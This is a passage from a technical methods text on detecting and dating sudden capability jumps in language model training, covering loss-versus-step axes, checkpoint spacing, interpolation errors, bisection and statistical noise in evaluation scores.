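Du and colleagues point out that the answer loss, the total loss on the right answer to a question, has the same form as the pre-training loss but can behave differently. Pre-training loss is an average over all the training documents, and a model predicts some of them much better than others. If the training data contain nothing like the question, the answer loss also depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size even when the pre-training loss is the same.

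The agreement between models of different sizes is therefore an empirical finding that might not hold for other data or architectures. A researcher can check whether the metric caused a bend by plotting the answer loss against the pre-training loss and looking for a bend there too, as in the earlier comparison of runs A and B.

### A replication with small models

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* tests the same idea on a smaller scale, with an invented task. Each training sequence contains segments from several time series, each with its own label. When a label appears for the second time, the model has to recall the series and predict its next value. Of the four models, which had between 212,000 and 10.7 million parameters, the larger ones learned to do this after fewer training examples, but all four made the transition at nearly the same held-out loss, the 0.065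 mentioned earlier. In another version of the test, the smallest model made it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. These losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with losses in nats.

A related ability, using the first value of a resumed series to predict the second, began to emerge in all four models at a different loss, slightly above 0.1. Each ability therefore had its own loss threshold, which was roughly the same across model sizes.

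The held-out loss includes the error on the recall task, so the two axes are not independent. Guessing gives an average squared error of about 1 on the first value of a resumed series, while the trained medium-sized model has a median error of about 0.015. If 1 per cent of the positions in a sequence required this kind of recall, learning it would lower the overall loss by about 0.01, which is noticeable beside a threshold of 0.065. A researcher can avoid the problem by leaving the tested positions out of the loss on the horizontal axis.

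The larger models also overfitted late in training, so their held-out loss rose again. On a loss axis the curve then turns back on itself, and an early checkpoint without an ability can have the same loss as a late one with it. Joining the points in order of training shows this, whereas sorting them by loss would mix the two periods.

### When the loss is nearly flat

Plotting the score against loss can also create apparent jumps. The slope of the curve is the change in the score divided by the fall in loss, so it becomes very large when the loss has almost stopped falling, even if the score rises by the same amount in every interval between checkpoints.

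| Interval between checkpoints | Rise in score | Fall in loss (nats) | Rise per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

The ability improves at a constant rate, but when plotted against loss, its last rise is 25 times as steep as its first. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, so any ability that keeps improving late in training will tend to show this pattern.

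Measurement error makes the problem worse. The slope would be uncertain by about 15 per cent if the loss fell by 0.02 nats, even with the standard error of 0.003 nats calculated earlier for testing both checkpoints on the same documents. If each checkpoint were tested on fresh documents, the slope would mean very little.

The reverse mistake can happen early in training. If a score rises by 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints while the loss falls by 2 nats, the behaviour has changed abruptly, but the slope is only 0.3 per nat, lower than any in the table. Researchers should therefore plot the score against both steps and loss. A rise that is steep only against loss probably reflects the flattening of the loss curve. If the rise is steep only against steps, that suggests general improvement.

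### Different data, tokenisers and schedules

A loss threshold from one family of models can't be applied to another. Du and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training loss depends on the training data and on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. In their own plots, the Pythia models reach losses between 1.6 and 1.9 on the Pile, well below the 2.2 threshold, yet none of them does better than guessing on MMLU.

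The tokeniser affects the loss per token because larger tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model's tokeniser divides a document into 250 tokens and another's divides it into 200. If the first model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and the second has a loss of 2.75, both have a total loss of 550 nats, so they predict the document equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest a similar correction, along with measuring loss on a shared set of public documents. That would make the losses comparable, but two models trained on different data could still reach the same loss on the shared documents after learning different things.

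The learning rate is a problem even when the data and tokeniser are the same, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not benefited from the lower learning rate that usually comes at the end. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by comparing two checkpoints from a run of 160 billion tokens with two models from complete runs of only 20 and 40 billion. They tested all four on general multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The figures are percentages, and "16 tries" counts a problem as solved if any of 16 answers is right.

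| Model | General tests | MATH level 1, one try | MATH level 1, 16 tries | MATH level 2, one try | MATH level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.1 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Full run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 14.9 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.1 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

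The checkpoints did worse than the completed models on every measure. The completed 20-billion-token model even beat the 40-billion-token checkpoint on all four MATH measures. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the unfinished learning-rate schedule and to data repetition that the checkpoints had not yet gone through, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The scores also look noisy, because the 40-billion-token checkpoint did worse than the 20-billion-token checkpoint from the same run on three of the four MATH measures.

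A curve that mixes checkpoints with completed models can contain a false jump. If the first five points come from the middle of a long run and the sixth from a finished model, the last rise will include the benefit of the lower learning rate at the end of training.

Plotting against loss removes part of this confound, because a lower learning rate usually lowers the loss too and so moves the point along the horizontal axis. The intermediate checkpoints of the 28 additional models that Du and colleagues trained followed the same trend as the finished models, though with more scatter. The EvoLM comparison suggests that loss may not capture everything. The checkpoints were less than half a point behind on the general tests, but at 40 billion tokens they solved only about half as many MATH problems in 16 tries.

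### Measuring how far the weights have moved

Training steps can also differ in length. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may make larger changes at some times than at others, even with a constant learning rate. If its steps were five times as long as usual for 1,000 steps, the model would travel as far as it normally does in 5,000, and an ordinary improvement could look like a jump. To check this, a researcher can replace the step number with a measure based on the weights. Writing θ_t for the list of all weights at step t, and ‖ ‖ for the length of such a list treated as a vector, the main options are:

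- **Weight norm,** ‖θ_t‖, which is the overall size of the weights.
- **Distance from initialisation,** ‖θ_t − θ_0‖, which is how far the weights are from where they started.
- **Path length,** the sum of ‖θ_(s+1) − θ_s‖ over all steps s so far, which is how far the weights have travelled in total.

Path length best matches the worry about long steps, and it never decreases. The other two can stay constant while the weights move a long way, for instance by circling the starting point. Path length is also the hardest to recover afterwards, because you can calculate only the straight-line distance between saved checkpoints.

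Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, applied this kind of check to how models learn grammar. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words in a text, with three different seeds. In each run they found a steep drop in loss spanning 20,000 to 30,000 steps, with two abrupt changes inside it. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A loss axis would have been a poor choice because it would have stretched out the period they wanted to examine.

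They placed each change at the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the metric and Δ is a fixed distance, such as 5,000 steps. The formula finds the point at which the curve turns upwards most sharply. Every curve has such a point, including a smooth one, so the formula can date a jump but can't establish that there was one. The date also depends on the axis, since an interval of 5,000 steps covers most of a logarithmic axis early in training and almost none of it later.

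Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remained when they replaced training steps with a continuous alternative such as weight norm, and also when they used continuous metrics. The weight norm result makes it unlikely that the transitions were just a spurt in weight growth. It doesn't rule out a period of unusually long steps, because the weights can move quickly without changing in overall size. How far the weights move is also an imperfect guide to how much behaviour changes. In networks with normalisation layers, for example, some weights can double without affecting the output.

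No choice of axis can show whether the same jump would happen under different training settings, because testing that requires training the model again. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that abrupt transitions come mainly from poorly chosen settings that make training unstable, in which case a better architecture or optimiser might remove them.

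## What a coarse set of checkpoints can and cannot show

Changing the horizontal axis moves the points on a curve but doesn't add any. The curve is unknown between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the line joining them on a plot is a guess. The size of the gap therefore limits what a researcher can conclude about how sharp a jump was, when it happened and what else changed at the same time.

### What two neighbouring readings establish

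Suppose an ability has made less than 10 per cent of its total rise at step a and more than 90 per cent at step b, and that it only grows in between. The curve must cross both levels inside the gap, so

0 < transition width < b − a

and the onset interval runs from a to b. Nothing finer follows. The change could have taken most of the gap or a few steps, at either end or in the middle. If the ability has made only 60 per cent of its rise at step b, even the upper bound fails, because the curve reaches 90 per cent somewhere later.

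Putting a lower bound on a transition's width requires at least two checkpoints inside it. If two checkpoints 3,000 steps apart both lie between the 10 and 90 per cent levels, the transition took more than 3,000 steps. Coarse checkpoints can therefore show that a change was slow, or that it took less than the gap between two checkpoints, but not how much less.

A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, makes this concrete. With its centre at step 1,500, it is

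p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 1,500) / s))

where s sets the steepness and the transition width is 2 ln 9 × s, or about 4.4s. The table compares s = 100 with s = 1.

| Step | Score, width about 440 steps | Score, width about 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.993 | 1 |

A researcher who has only the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 can't tell these curves apart with a 200-question test. At step 1,000, the gradual model gets 1.3 questions right on average and the abrupt one gets none. One lucky guess or one error in the answer key would hide the difference. Even without either, the gradual model scores zero 26 per cent of the time. An extra checkpoint at step 1,400 or 1,600 would help, but one at step 1,500 wouldn't, because both curves pass through 0.5 there.

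Fitting a logistic curve to the two scores doesn't solve the problem. If the model gets one question right at the first checkpoint and one wrong at the second, the fitted width is 415 steps. If it gets every question wrong at the first and every question right at the second, the fitted width is zero. But these scores show only that the true rates are probably below 1.5 per cent and above 98.5 per cent, which allows a width of up to about 525 steps. Without the assumption that the curve is logistic, the limit is again the full 1,000 steps.

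### The gap in Pythia where copying appears

Pythia's checkpoints are unevenly spaced, and each training step uses about 2.1 million tokens.

| Neighbouring checkpoints | Gap in steps | Gap in tokens | Increase in total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 0.54 billion | 100% |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 1.02 billion | 95% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 100% |
| 10,000 and 11,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 10% |
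| 142,000 and 143,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |

The ability to copy repeated sequences appears in the second of these gaps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. It measured the copy advantage, which is how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage rose from 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion tokens to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint. The change appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five sets.

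Pythia has checkpoints at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), with none in between. Copying arrived somewhere within those 488 steps, so 2.1 billion tokens is only the first checkpoint after the change. Howe acknowledges that the spacing of the public checkpoints limits how precisely he can date events in Pythia. It also limits how precisely he can measure how abrupt they were. If 9.7 nats is at least nine tenths of the eventual advantage, the transition took fewer than 488 steps, but it could have taken 4 steps or 400.

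Howe considers the shared timing consistent with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that batch size and sequence length largely determine when copying appears. However, checkpoints this far apart could easily have shown the same timing even if the models differed. In 30 small models that Howe trained with different seeds, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If the Pythia models varied by the same factor, with copying appearing between steps 600 and 786, for example, they would all seem to change at step 1,000. The checkpoints also can't show whether Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which puts the change near step 510 at the latest, was wrong by a few steps or by several hundred.

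*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) has a more informative measurement from the same part of training. It tracked how strongly attention heads in two Pythia models attend to the previous token, a step towards copying. The score stayed at its baseline until about 0.5 billion tokens, close to step 256, then reached 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. The paper calls this formation sharp, but the rise was already underway at step 512 and could have taken up to 744 steps, about three quarters of the training up to step 1,000. The matching scores of 0.37 are better evidence of shared timing than matching zeros would be, because two models at very different stages of a rise would usually have different scores.

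The Pythia readings are too far apart to test Howe's forecasting rule. In his small models, copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the previous-token score passed 0.1. In Pythia, the score passed 0.1 between steps 256 and 512, and copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, so the ratio could be anything from 1 to 3.9.

Coarse checkpoints limit the comparison with fixed-document loss in the same way. A researcher with loss figures only at steps 512 and 1,000 can't tell whether the overall loss fell fastest when copying appeared or 200 steps earlier.

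### Changes before the first measurement

Measurements can also start too late. A widely cited plot from OpenAI showed two sharp transitions in the loss, one just before 100 million tokens and one just before a billion. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, Stella Biderman, posting as BlancheMinerva, was puzzled that the plot for her 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX, seemed to lack the early phase. Someone on a chat server pointed out that her plot started too far to the right to show it.

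Biderman first logged the loss at step 300, after about 930 million tokens at 3.1 million tokens per step. By then the first transition was over and the second nearly so. Starting there had seemed early enough because the first 300 steps were only 0.23 per cent of a run of 400 billion tokens. In her thread, she gives the end of the initial phase as 20 million tokens and also as 0.05 per cent of training, which would be 200 million. These figures conflict, but both are well before her first measurement.

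Public checkpoints can also start too late to show when a capability appeared. The earliest one for OLMoE, a model in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, comes after 20 billion tokens and already contains induction heads. The paper's figure of 20 billion tokens is therefore only an upper limit on when these heads formed. If OLMoE learned to copy after as many tokens as Pythia did, it learned about a tenth of the way to that checkpoint.

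Sometimes early checkpoints exist but the test doesn't work on them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. The researchers examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and first found usable directions after 0.22 per cent of training. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was not coherent enough, or did not express the trait clearly enough, for their method to work. They point out that the directions may have existed sooner. Because a failed measurement doesn't show that a direction was absent, the onset interval starts at the beginning of training rather than at the last checkpoint where the method failed.

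### Shifted dates and false coincidences

The lowest point of a dip may also fall between checkpoints, in which case the recorded minimum is at the wrong step and shallower than the true one. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, examined how much this matters. He trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and tracked roughly how many dimensions their internal representations used. This number fell to a minimum early in training and recovered before the models could do the harder tasks.

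Billa measured the representations at 76 to 206 checkpoints, depending on the model. He found that coarser sampling could shift the minimum by a few hundred steps, but that the minimum still came before the ability on every hard task. The order held because the two events were far apart. The representations shrank during the first 200 to 1,000 steps, while the models learned two-digit addition between steps 2,600 and 5,700. But the models learned to copy five symbols between steps 400 and 700, so a shift of a few hundred steps could reverse the order on that task. Billa says that on easy tasks the two events happen together and the minimum gives no detectable warning.

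Coarse checkpoints can show that a warning came before an ability but leave the length of the warning uncertain. On a logical deduction task, Billa reports that the recovery came about 49,000 steps before the ability in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The recovery was complete by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000 and 24 per cent at step 50,000. On those figures alone, the ability could have begun to appear soon after step 10,000, which would make the warning closer to 9,000 steps.

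Two changes that happen between the same two checkpoints also look simultaneous, even if one came well before the other. In Howe's Pythia results, the score for induction heads rose from 0.019 to 0.93 over the same 488 steps in which the copy advantage rose. The heads may have formed first and produced the ability, or both may have grown together, and these readings can't distinguish the two cases.

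A single checkpoint between two events is enough to show which came first. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22, above Howe's threshold of 0.1, but no copying ability. It had this ability by the next checkpoint he tested, at 21 billion tokens. The previous-token heads therefore came first, but their lead could have been anywhere from very short to almost 21 billion tokens.

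Coarse checkpoints also make it uncertain how far apart two events were. In OLMo 1B, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* dates induction heads to 23 billion tokens and strong attention to the start-of-text marker in at least half the heads to 264 billion. The paper describes the separation as 10-fold to 20-fold across the two OLMo-family models it studied. The preceding checkpoints it lists are at 10 billion and 117 billion tokens, so the true ratio in OLMo 1B could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. The two intervals don't overlap, so the induction heads did come first.

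### Lines between the points

Developmental psychologists face the same problem when they visit children once a month and join the results with a line. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) took daily records of 32 motor skills in infants, removed days to simulate visits 2 to 31 days apart, and filled the gaps by interpolation. Skills that had come and gone for weeks seemed to arrive in one step, and the estimated ages of onset became less accurate. The distortion was severe for visits more than seven days apart.

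Sparse measurements of a graded quantity can instead make abrupt changes look smooth. Adolph and colleagues cite work on infants' height, which can increase by as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not change for days or weeks. Growth charts based on quarterly or yearly measurements show a smooth curve. Similarly, a model's score might rise by 5 percentage points in each of six successive 1,000-step gaps between checkpoints. The improvement would look steady, but each rise could have taken only ten steps. Scores from widely spaced checkpoints are therefore weak evidence for gradual learning as well as for sudden learning.

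Engineers have a rule to sample a signal more than twice per cycle of its highest frequency, which requires knowing that frequency in advance. Adolph and colleagues point out that nobody knows the equivalent for a developing skill, so researchers have to find a suitable interval by trying finer ones. The same applies to a new ability in a language model.

Some analyses assume that the weights moved in a straight line from one checkpoint to the next. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) does this for Pythia. It describes training as movement along a small number of directions in weight space, and estimates how much each direction contributed to changes in the model's output. The total change in output depends only on the two endpoints, so matching that total can't confirm the path between them. In small models trained on an induction task, the average number of directions needed to account for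 90 per cent of the effect rose from 2.0 to 3.0 when the checkpoint spacing fell from 1,000 steps to 100. Honarvar therefore describes the count for Pythia as dependent on resolution.

### Choosing the grid before training

The cheapest remedy is to save more checkpoints early, when a few hundred steps can change a model a great deal. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, made the spacing grow in proportion to the step number, plus a constant. Their runs lasted a million steps, and the spacing rose from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. These figures imply that the spacing at step t was

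d(t) ≈ 100 + 0.0249t

and that checkpoint number n came at about step 4,016 × (e^(0.0249n) − 1). This reaches a million steps at about n = 222, in line with the 222 checkpoints they report. The table compares the rule with Pythia's grid and with Billa's, which has a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that.

| Near step | Pythia's gap | Gap under the rule from Chang and colleagues | Billa's gap |
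|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 488 | 119 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 137 | 100 |
| 15,000 | 1,000 | 474 | 500 |
| 120,000 | 1,000 | 3,088 | 2,000 |

Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, the rule used by Chang and colleagues would need about 145 checkpoints, slightly fewer than Pythia has. It would have split the gap in which copying appeared into about four intervals. Late in training, however, the spacing would grow to about 3,700 steps, compared with Pythia's 1,000. A lab more concerned about abilities that appear late might prefer to keep evenly spaced checkpoints and add extra ones early in training.

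Gaps measured in steps are hard to compare between runs because the number of tokens per step varies. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has a checkpoint every 250 steps, while Pythia has one every 1,000. But each step of the *K2-Horizon* model uses about 34 million tokens, so its gap is 8.4 billion tokens, four times as large as Pythia's.

Storing 145 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and several times that if they include everything required to resume training. Testing them can also take a lot of computing time. Billa used about 146 GPU-hours to train small classifiers on the internal states of his models at every checkpoint. He estimates that about 50 checkpoints per model size, from around the time the abilities appeared, would have been enough to support his conclusions, which would have taken 30 GPU-hours. But a researcher would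 first need a coarser search to find out which 50 to test.

A dense set of saved checkpoints doesn't help if the researcher tests only a few. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used 20 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used 19. Both selections have a gap of at least 47,000 steps late in training. Such gaps may be fine for studying broad trends, but a researcher who finds a jump across one should test the saved checkpoints inside it before training anything new.

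### Filling a gap afterwards

If no checkpoint exists inside the gap, a researcher can resume training from the one before it and save more often. Repeating steps 512 to 1,000 of a Pythia run would take 0.34 per cent of the original training, and saving every 10 steps would add 48 checkpoints. Later gaps can require more retraining. The OLMo 1B gap between 117 and 264 billion tokens is 70,000 steps long, or nearly 5 per cent of the run.

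The new steps are a reliable guide to the old ones only if the run resumes exactly where it left off. This requires restoring the weights, the position in the data, the learning rate and the state of the optimiser, which includes running averages of recent adjustments. When the *K2-Horizon* team began the second phase of pre-training, they kept only the weights and took 1,000 steps to raise the learning rate back to its peak. If a researcher restarted Pythia at step 512 in this way, the learning rate would still be below its peak at step 1,000, and copying might appear at a different time or develop at a different speed.

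Researchers can check the resumed run against the original checkpoint at the far end of the gap. If the resumed run reaches step 1,000 with nearly the same weights and scores, its intermediate checkpoints are a good guide to what happened in the original run. Otherwise, it is a new run that shares its early history with the original. Training again from the beginning, as Dahiya and Blondin did when they saved a Pythia model every 50 steps, also produces a new run, so it shows how sharp the change can be but not exactly when it happened in the original.

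*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how strongly a small model favoured particular words during 50 steps of further training, with a measurement after every step, the finest spacing possible. In one case the measure barely moved for nine steps and then jumped, while in another it rose continuously from the first step. Measurements taken only at the start and end could have looked the same in both cases.

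When there are too many checkpoints to test them all, bisection can find the onset with few tests. The researcher tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half of the gap in which the ability goes from absent to present, and repeats. With 48 extra checkpoints in the Pythia gap, six tests narrow the onset to an interval of about 10 steps. Finding the transition width takes two searches, one for the 10 per cent level and one for the 90.

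Bisection, which Baherwani and colleagues also use, assumes that the ability never disappears once it appears. Suppose it appears at step 600, vanishes at step 650 and returns permanently at step 900. The model fails the first test, near step 756, so the search moves to the later half, misses the first appearance and reports an onset at step 900. A noisy test can also send the search to the wrong half. First testing a few evenly spaced checkpoints across the whole gap makes both errors less likely, though a short reversal could still fall between those checkpoints.

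### Reporting the onset as an interval

A single date can look more precise than the checkpoint spacing allows. Billa dates three-digit-range abilities and other tasks to the first of at least three consecutive checkpoints with an accuracy of 50 per cent or more. Two-digit multiplication is dated to step 54,000 in one of his models and step 56,000 in another. His checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart by then, so the first model reached 50 per cent between steps 52,000 and 54,000 and the second between steps 54,000 and 56,000. The real difference could be close to zero or close to 4,000 steps. The three-checkpoint requirement also becomes stricter as the spacing grows, because three checkpoints span 200 steps early in training but 4,000 late.

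*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) defines the formation of an induction head as a window with a start and an end. A report of any jump can usefully do the same by giving the last checkpoint without the ability, the first with it, the scores at both and the threshold that separates them. For Howe's result, this would be a copy advantage of 0.022 nats at step 512 and 9.7 nats at step 1,000, with a threshold of 2 nats and no checkpoint between those steps. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints cross the threshold within this 488-step interval, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether they cross it at the same step.

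## Noise, reversals and repeated training runs

Closely spaced checkpoints narrow down when a score rose. They don't show whether the rise would also appear on a new set of questions, last beyond the next few checkpoints, or happen again in a second training run.

### The error on a single score

If a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly and the test has N independent questions, the standard error of its accuracy is

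SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that scores 41 per cent on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 34 to 48 per cent. With 2,000 questions it would run from 39 to 43.

This formula fails when accuracy is near zero, the range that matters most for studying onset. A model that gets every question wrong has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that even with 100 questions, these 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100 per cent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust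 the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for answers marked right or wrong. After a score of zero, the Wilson interval's upper end is 3.84 / (N + 3.84), which is 16 per cent for 20 questions and 3.7 per cent for 100.

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, the error on the change depends on how many answers flipped. If b questions went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is

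√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose accuracy on 100 questions rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If 10 answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, the standard error of the rise is 3 points and the rise is clear. If 30 improved and 20 got worse, the standard error is 7 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

Fluctuations in a training curve understate the total error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Researchers usually test every checkpoint on the same questions, so a lucky choice can affect the whole curve without making it fluctuate. A researcher who claims that an ability improved, and not just the score on one test, has to allow for both kinds of noise.

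### Searching for the largest jump

These intervals apply to a comparison chosen in advance. A researcher who looks through many tasks and checkpoints for the largest rise will find a big one even if nothing changed.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 50 tests of 200 questions each at 154 checkpoints, and the model always has an even chance of answering each question correctly. Each test has 153 intervals between checkpoints, which makes 7,650 in all. The standard error of the change in score over each interval is 5 percentage points, so a rise of 19 points in one interval chosen in advance would be very unusual. But there is about an even chance of a rise that large in at least one of the 7,650 intervals. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent, the researcher would have to ignore rises below about 22 points.

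Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of this selection effect in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tried to predict from a model's internals which checkpoints would do well on their tests, and for each measure they picked the layer with the best correlation. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers put through the same selection reached 0.4.

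A simple remedy is to find the jump with half of the questions and measure its size with the other half. The chance errors that made the interval stand out in the first half are unlikely to recur in the second.

### Persistence and a criterion fixed in advance

Requiring a model to meet the criterion at several consecutive checkpoints removes most false onsets. Suppose its true accuracy stays at 40 per cent and the criterion is 50 per cent on a 50-question test. It will meet the criterion by luck at about one checkpoint in ten, so over 100 checkpoints a false onset is almost certain. Requiring three in a row reduces the chance of a false onset over those 100 checkpoints to about 8 per cent.

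That calculation assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent. A badly worded question that favours the model will favour it at every checkpoint, so requiring persistence does not remove that error. The requirement also excludes real abilities that last for only one or two checkpoints, so the researcher should still report these as brief crossings.

The criterion should be an absolute level, such as 50 per cent accuracy, chosen before anyone looks at the curve. A relative criterion, such as halfway between the lowest and highest scores, will always produce an onset. If a model guesses throughout on 200 four-option questions, its scores over 100 checkpoints will range from about 17 to 33 per cent, crossing the halfway point many times but almost never reaching 50 per cent. Meeting an absolute criterion shows that the model has the ability, but not that the ability appeared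 suddenly, because a slow improvement would also reach that level. To claim a jump, the researcher should also set in advance a minimum change between neighbouring checkpoints.

### An 81-point fall and recovery

A score can change by far more than sampling error can explain, then change back at the next checkpoint. Wen and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model, on simple arithmetic. Each prompt contained 32 solved problems whose answers ran in order from 1 to 32, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. For example, the right answer to 68 − 62 is 6, but continuing the sequence gives 33. The model got credit if it gave the right answer a higher probability than it gave 33.

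The model's accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The test had 494 problems, so the Wilson interval is 77 to 84 per cent for the first score and 0 to 0.8 per cent for the second. Each score is an average over four random draws of the solved problems, so an average of zero means the model scored zero with all four.

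Choosing at random between the two answers would score about 50 per cent, so a score of zero shows that the model consistently chose the answer that continued the sequence. The model may still have been able to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens, but this prompt no longer led it to do so.

A coarser set of checkpoints would have told a different story, depending on where the readings fell.

| Checkpoints tested (trillion tokens) | Accuracy | What a researcher might report |
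|---|---|---|
| 2.17 and 2.21 | 81%, 81.7% | A plateau |
| 2.19 and 2.21 | 0%, 81.7% | A sudden and lasting gain |
| 2.17 and 2.19 | 81%, 0% | A sudden and lasting loss |
| All three | 81%, 0%, 81.7% | A reversal |

A series of checkpoints that began at 2.19 trillion tokens would show an apparent gain, and one that ended there would show an apparent loss. In both cases, the researcher could give a correct onset interval for the crossing and still be wrong about whether the change lasted. A safety evaluator who tested only the middle checkpoint would have found no sign of the behaviour.

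Wen and colleagues found similar reversals on other tests and in a second model family, Apertus. In one test, they gave OLMo 3 32B biographical facts about Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model identified him about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. They sampled 200 answers per question, so there is little prediction noise. But they asked only five questions, so the swings are weak evidence of how the model would handle such questions in general.

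When an ability comes and goes like this, the point in training where it first appears is a poor summary. It helps to also report the share of checkpoints in each stretch of training that meet the criterion.

### Testing four other explanations

Wen and colleagues considered whether the reversals could come from general evaluation noise, an unstable optimiser, the choice of metric or trouble following instructions.

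To check for general noise, they scored the models on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. Accuracy was stable throughout. A damaged checkpoint file, a fault in the shared evaluation code or a model that had become worse overall would probably have lowered these scores too. The ordinary datasets therefore serve much the same purpose as fixed-document loss, but use tasks instead of text.

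In another of the tests, the prompt labels positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Review datasets with the true labels are an especially close control for this test, and Wen and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that accuracy on them stayed between 80 and 100 per cent. With the labels swapped, accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. Both versions used the same kind of text, so the swings came from the conflict between the examples and what the model had already learned. Scores on paraphrased reviews also rose and fell at the same checkpoints as scores on the originals, which would be unlikely if accidents of wording caused the swings.

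The arithmetic test has no control this close. The best one would use the same problems with the 32 examples shuffled so that their answers no longer formed a sequence. Ordinary questions may also be less sensitive than these tests, which are designed to have two plausible answers. A small shift in probabilities can change the model's answer when two options are almost equally likely, but may not affect its answer to an easy question.

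The evidence against an unstable optimiser is weaker. An optimiser can make the weights oscillate while the loss falls, and the model's behaviour might oscillate with them. Wen and colleagues restored the optimiser's state at a checkpoint, trained the model for one more step on random documents, and found almost no change in its answers, even at a high learning rate. This rules out oscillation from one step to the next. But the scores of 81 and 0 per cent are 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,000 steps at 10 million tokens per step, so the test could have missed a slower oscillation.

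They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the weights were swinging around a good midpoint, the averaged model should have behaved steadily. Averaging reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them, so such swings may explain part of the effect. Resuming training from just before a fall, with a lower learning rate, would be a more direct test.

The reversals remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so accuracy's threshold can't be the whole cause. But this difference can also exaggerate a change when the two answers are close in probability. If the two probabilities add up to 1, moving the log-probability margin from 2 nats to −2 changes the difference from 0.76 to −0.76, while moving it from −4 to −8 changes the difference by less than 0.04.

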